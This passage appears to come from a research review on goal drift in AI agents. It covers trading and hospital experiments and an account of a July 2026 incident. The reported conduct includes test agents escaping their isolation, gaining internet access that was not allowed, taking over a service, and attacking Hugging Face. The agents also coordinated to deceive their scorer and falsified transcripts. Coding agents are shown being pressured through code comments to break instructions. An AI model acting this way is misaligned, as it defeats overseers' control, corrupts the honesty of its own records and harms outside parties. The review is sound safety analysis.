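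Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. *Drift through action* is how much less of its available budget an agent spends on stocks that suit its goal than it does in a baseline run without pressure. If it spends 60% under pressure and 80% in the baseline run, the drift is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* is the extra proportion of the final portfolio made up of stocks that the agent should have sold after switching back to its original goal but kept. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

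| | Action drift under pressure, with a profit goal and brief instructions | After a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 | No drift through action in 240 runs, but 0.72 through inaction in the hardest setting |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 | More drift after longer temporary phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mostly through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 steps |

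Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in the first column and clearly the best in the second. This is partly because the experiments with a temporary goal used emphatic instructions, which told the agent to pursue one goal and ignore the other. Under pressure alone, the same emphasis greatly reduced drift in every model. With brief instructions and an emissions goal, the models scored only 0.25 to 0.37. A model's drift score therefore means little without the goal and the wording of the instructions.

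### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used emphatic instructions and measured drift from the current portfolio, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a drift score of zero. Under 30 steps of pressure, the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations.

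They then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked it to continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. After a longer run with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. The same problem could arise when developers have a strong model take over a task from a cheaper one, and a test that starts every model from a record without drift would not detect it.

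All the models in the pressure experiment continued from the same GPT-4o mini run, so it is unclear how typical the result is. The effect was also weaker in a second environment, where agents ordered the queue of patients in a hospital emergency department. They were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to favour those in greatest need. In this environment, most models recovered fully from the inherited record. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but they did not test that explanation.

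The hospital example also shows how an agent can deviate from its instructions without drifting from the reference standard. Most people would probably prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients. *Inherited Goal Drift* measures how closely agents follow their instructions, which is the right measure only if the instructions are the reference standard.

Agents may also abandon some instructions more readily than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models, using comments in the code to pressure them into breaking their instructions. The models readily broke instructions that conflicted with privacy or security, but resisted pressure to give up those values. In a test that set usefulness against privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking its instructions to breaking them almost every time. Violations tended to become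 more common as a run continued, so a check in the first few steps could miss them. According to the paper, an attacker could exploit this behaviour by inventing a security problem in a comment.

### Drift or something else?

An agent may perform worse late in a run without having drifted from its goal. The result may be due to chance, the agent may have lost track of its instructions, or the later task may be harder. Researchers can measure random variation by repeating the whole run. They can test for loss of context by restating the instructions, or by replacing the agent's history with neutral text of the same length. They can check for ordinary error on a harder task by giving the same task to a fresh agent. If the fresh agent also fails, drift isn't needed to explain the first agent's failure.

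Arike and colleagues came closest to doing all of this. They repeated each main setting 20 times. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, most drift scores were much lower. Distance from the instructions therefore explains little of the drift. When they erased the history but kept the portfolio, the scores no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase, so the portfolio's growing complexity doesn't explain the drift either.

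The most likely remaining cause is that agents copy the pattern of their own past actions, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive. When they replaced those actions with meaningless text, the agents got worse at the task as the number of meaningless examples grew. The models most prone to drift also tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

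At the end, they also asked each agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually named a goal that differed from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This makes ordinary error a less likely explanation, because an agent that was merely bad at trading should still have been able to state its goal.

The drift scores count any run that does better than its baseline as zero, so random variation can raise the average but not lower it. If the difference between a run and its baseline were only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average drift score would be about 0.04. The large scores are far above this, but the small ones could be noise.

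Menon and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Many of the newer models identified the right goal and bought the right shares, but failed to sell the old ones. This looks like poor execution, but the researchers count it as drift because the instructions were explicit and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear wording. GPT-5 mini followed the goal perfectly only when the instructions stated that the budget included shares it already held.

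Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, gives much more alarming figures for systems in which several agents work together. In systems that drift, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people have to intervene about three times as often. However, Rath simulated all 847 workflows, and the labels used to judge whether answers are correct are also synthetic. Rath acknowledges the simulation in the abstract, but in the limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, with observation periods of up to 18 months.

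A simulation can show what follows from assumptions about drift, but not how often real agents drift. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath sorts systems by a stability index that combines 12 measures, including how often people intervene, so systems with low scores will tend to have more interventions. The claim that showing agents examples of their early behaviour reduces drift by 70.4% comes from the same simulation. The measures, which include choice of tools and disagreements between agents, may still help someone decide what to record. But the stability index, like the drift index for self-improving systems, mostly measures change, so a better way of working could lower the score.

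| | Random variation | Loss of context | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elcock and colleagues | Measured for test questions, but not for training | Unlikely to matter in short tests | Partly tested, with a check of general knowledge |
| Arike and colleagues | 20 runs per main setting | Tested directly | Partly tested, with baseline runs and erased histories |
| Menon and colleagues | 10 trading runs or 5 hospital runs per setting | Not separated | Partly tested, by changing the wording |
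| Rath | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |

Elcock and colleagues trained each combination of model, method and task only once. Their confidence intervals cover how much a score might change with different questions, but not with repeated training. A shifted result therefore shows that this trained model differs from the original, but the same method might not cause the same shift if the training were repeated. The broad difference between the two methods is more reliable because it appears across many results.

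### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The break-in followed two months of smaller incidents, so it is tempting to call it a case of drift. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

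| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, given a task it could not complete, tried and failed to get around the block on internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another | The report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal team noticed around this time |
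| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | OpenAI took it offline, fixed weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents found a new way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

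This record is unlike the score that falls by half a point at a time. If the standard is that agents must not bypass their restrictions, the first attempt on 8 May already violated it. The later events were also clear violations, and they became more serious. Detecting them didn't require a test for gradual change.

The gradual part may have been how people responded. Staff did not treat the June alert as a reason to stop the test, and when testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Judging each event separately made the pattern easier to miss. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

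Step-by-step escalation is easier to see within the July test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They first asked one another for help, then shared ways of cheating, and then organised large projects to deceive the program that scored them. The attack grew out of one of these projects, and about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

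Each project extended the one before it, so the group's behaviour escalated by steps. But METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which suggests that they had not forgotten their instructions or made an ordinary mistake. For an individual agent, joining was a clear departure from its task, whatever the group had done earlier.

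Neither account establishes whether training caused the behaviour. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Training could have reinforced the behaviour, but the timing alone does not prove it. METR looked almost entirely at records from 7 July onwards, and its investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents. It also had to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants full investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour or it emerged suddenly.

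An average drift score would have been a poor alarm in this test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 50 joined the message board in the first few hours. Even if each of those 50 had received the maximum drift score of 1, the average across 20,000 agents would have risen by only 0.0025. An alarm triggered by any forbidden connection could have gone off at the first one.

Such an alarm also needs records that the agents cannot alter. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to change the transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, although all the falsification it saw was small in scale.
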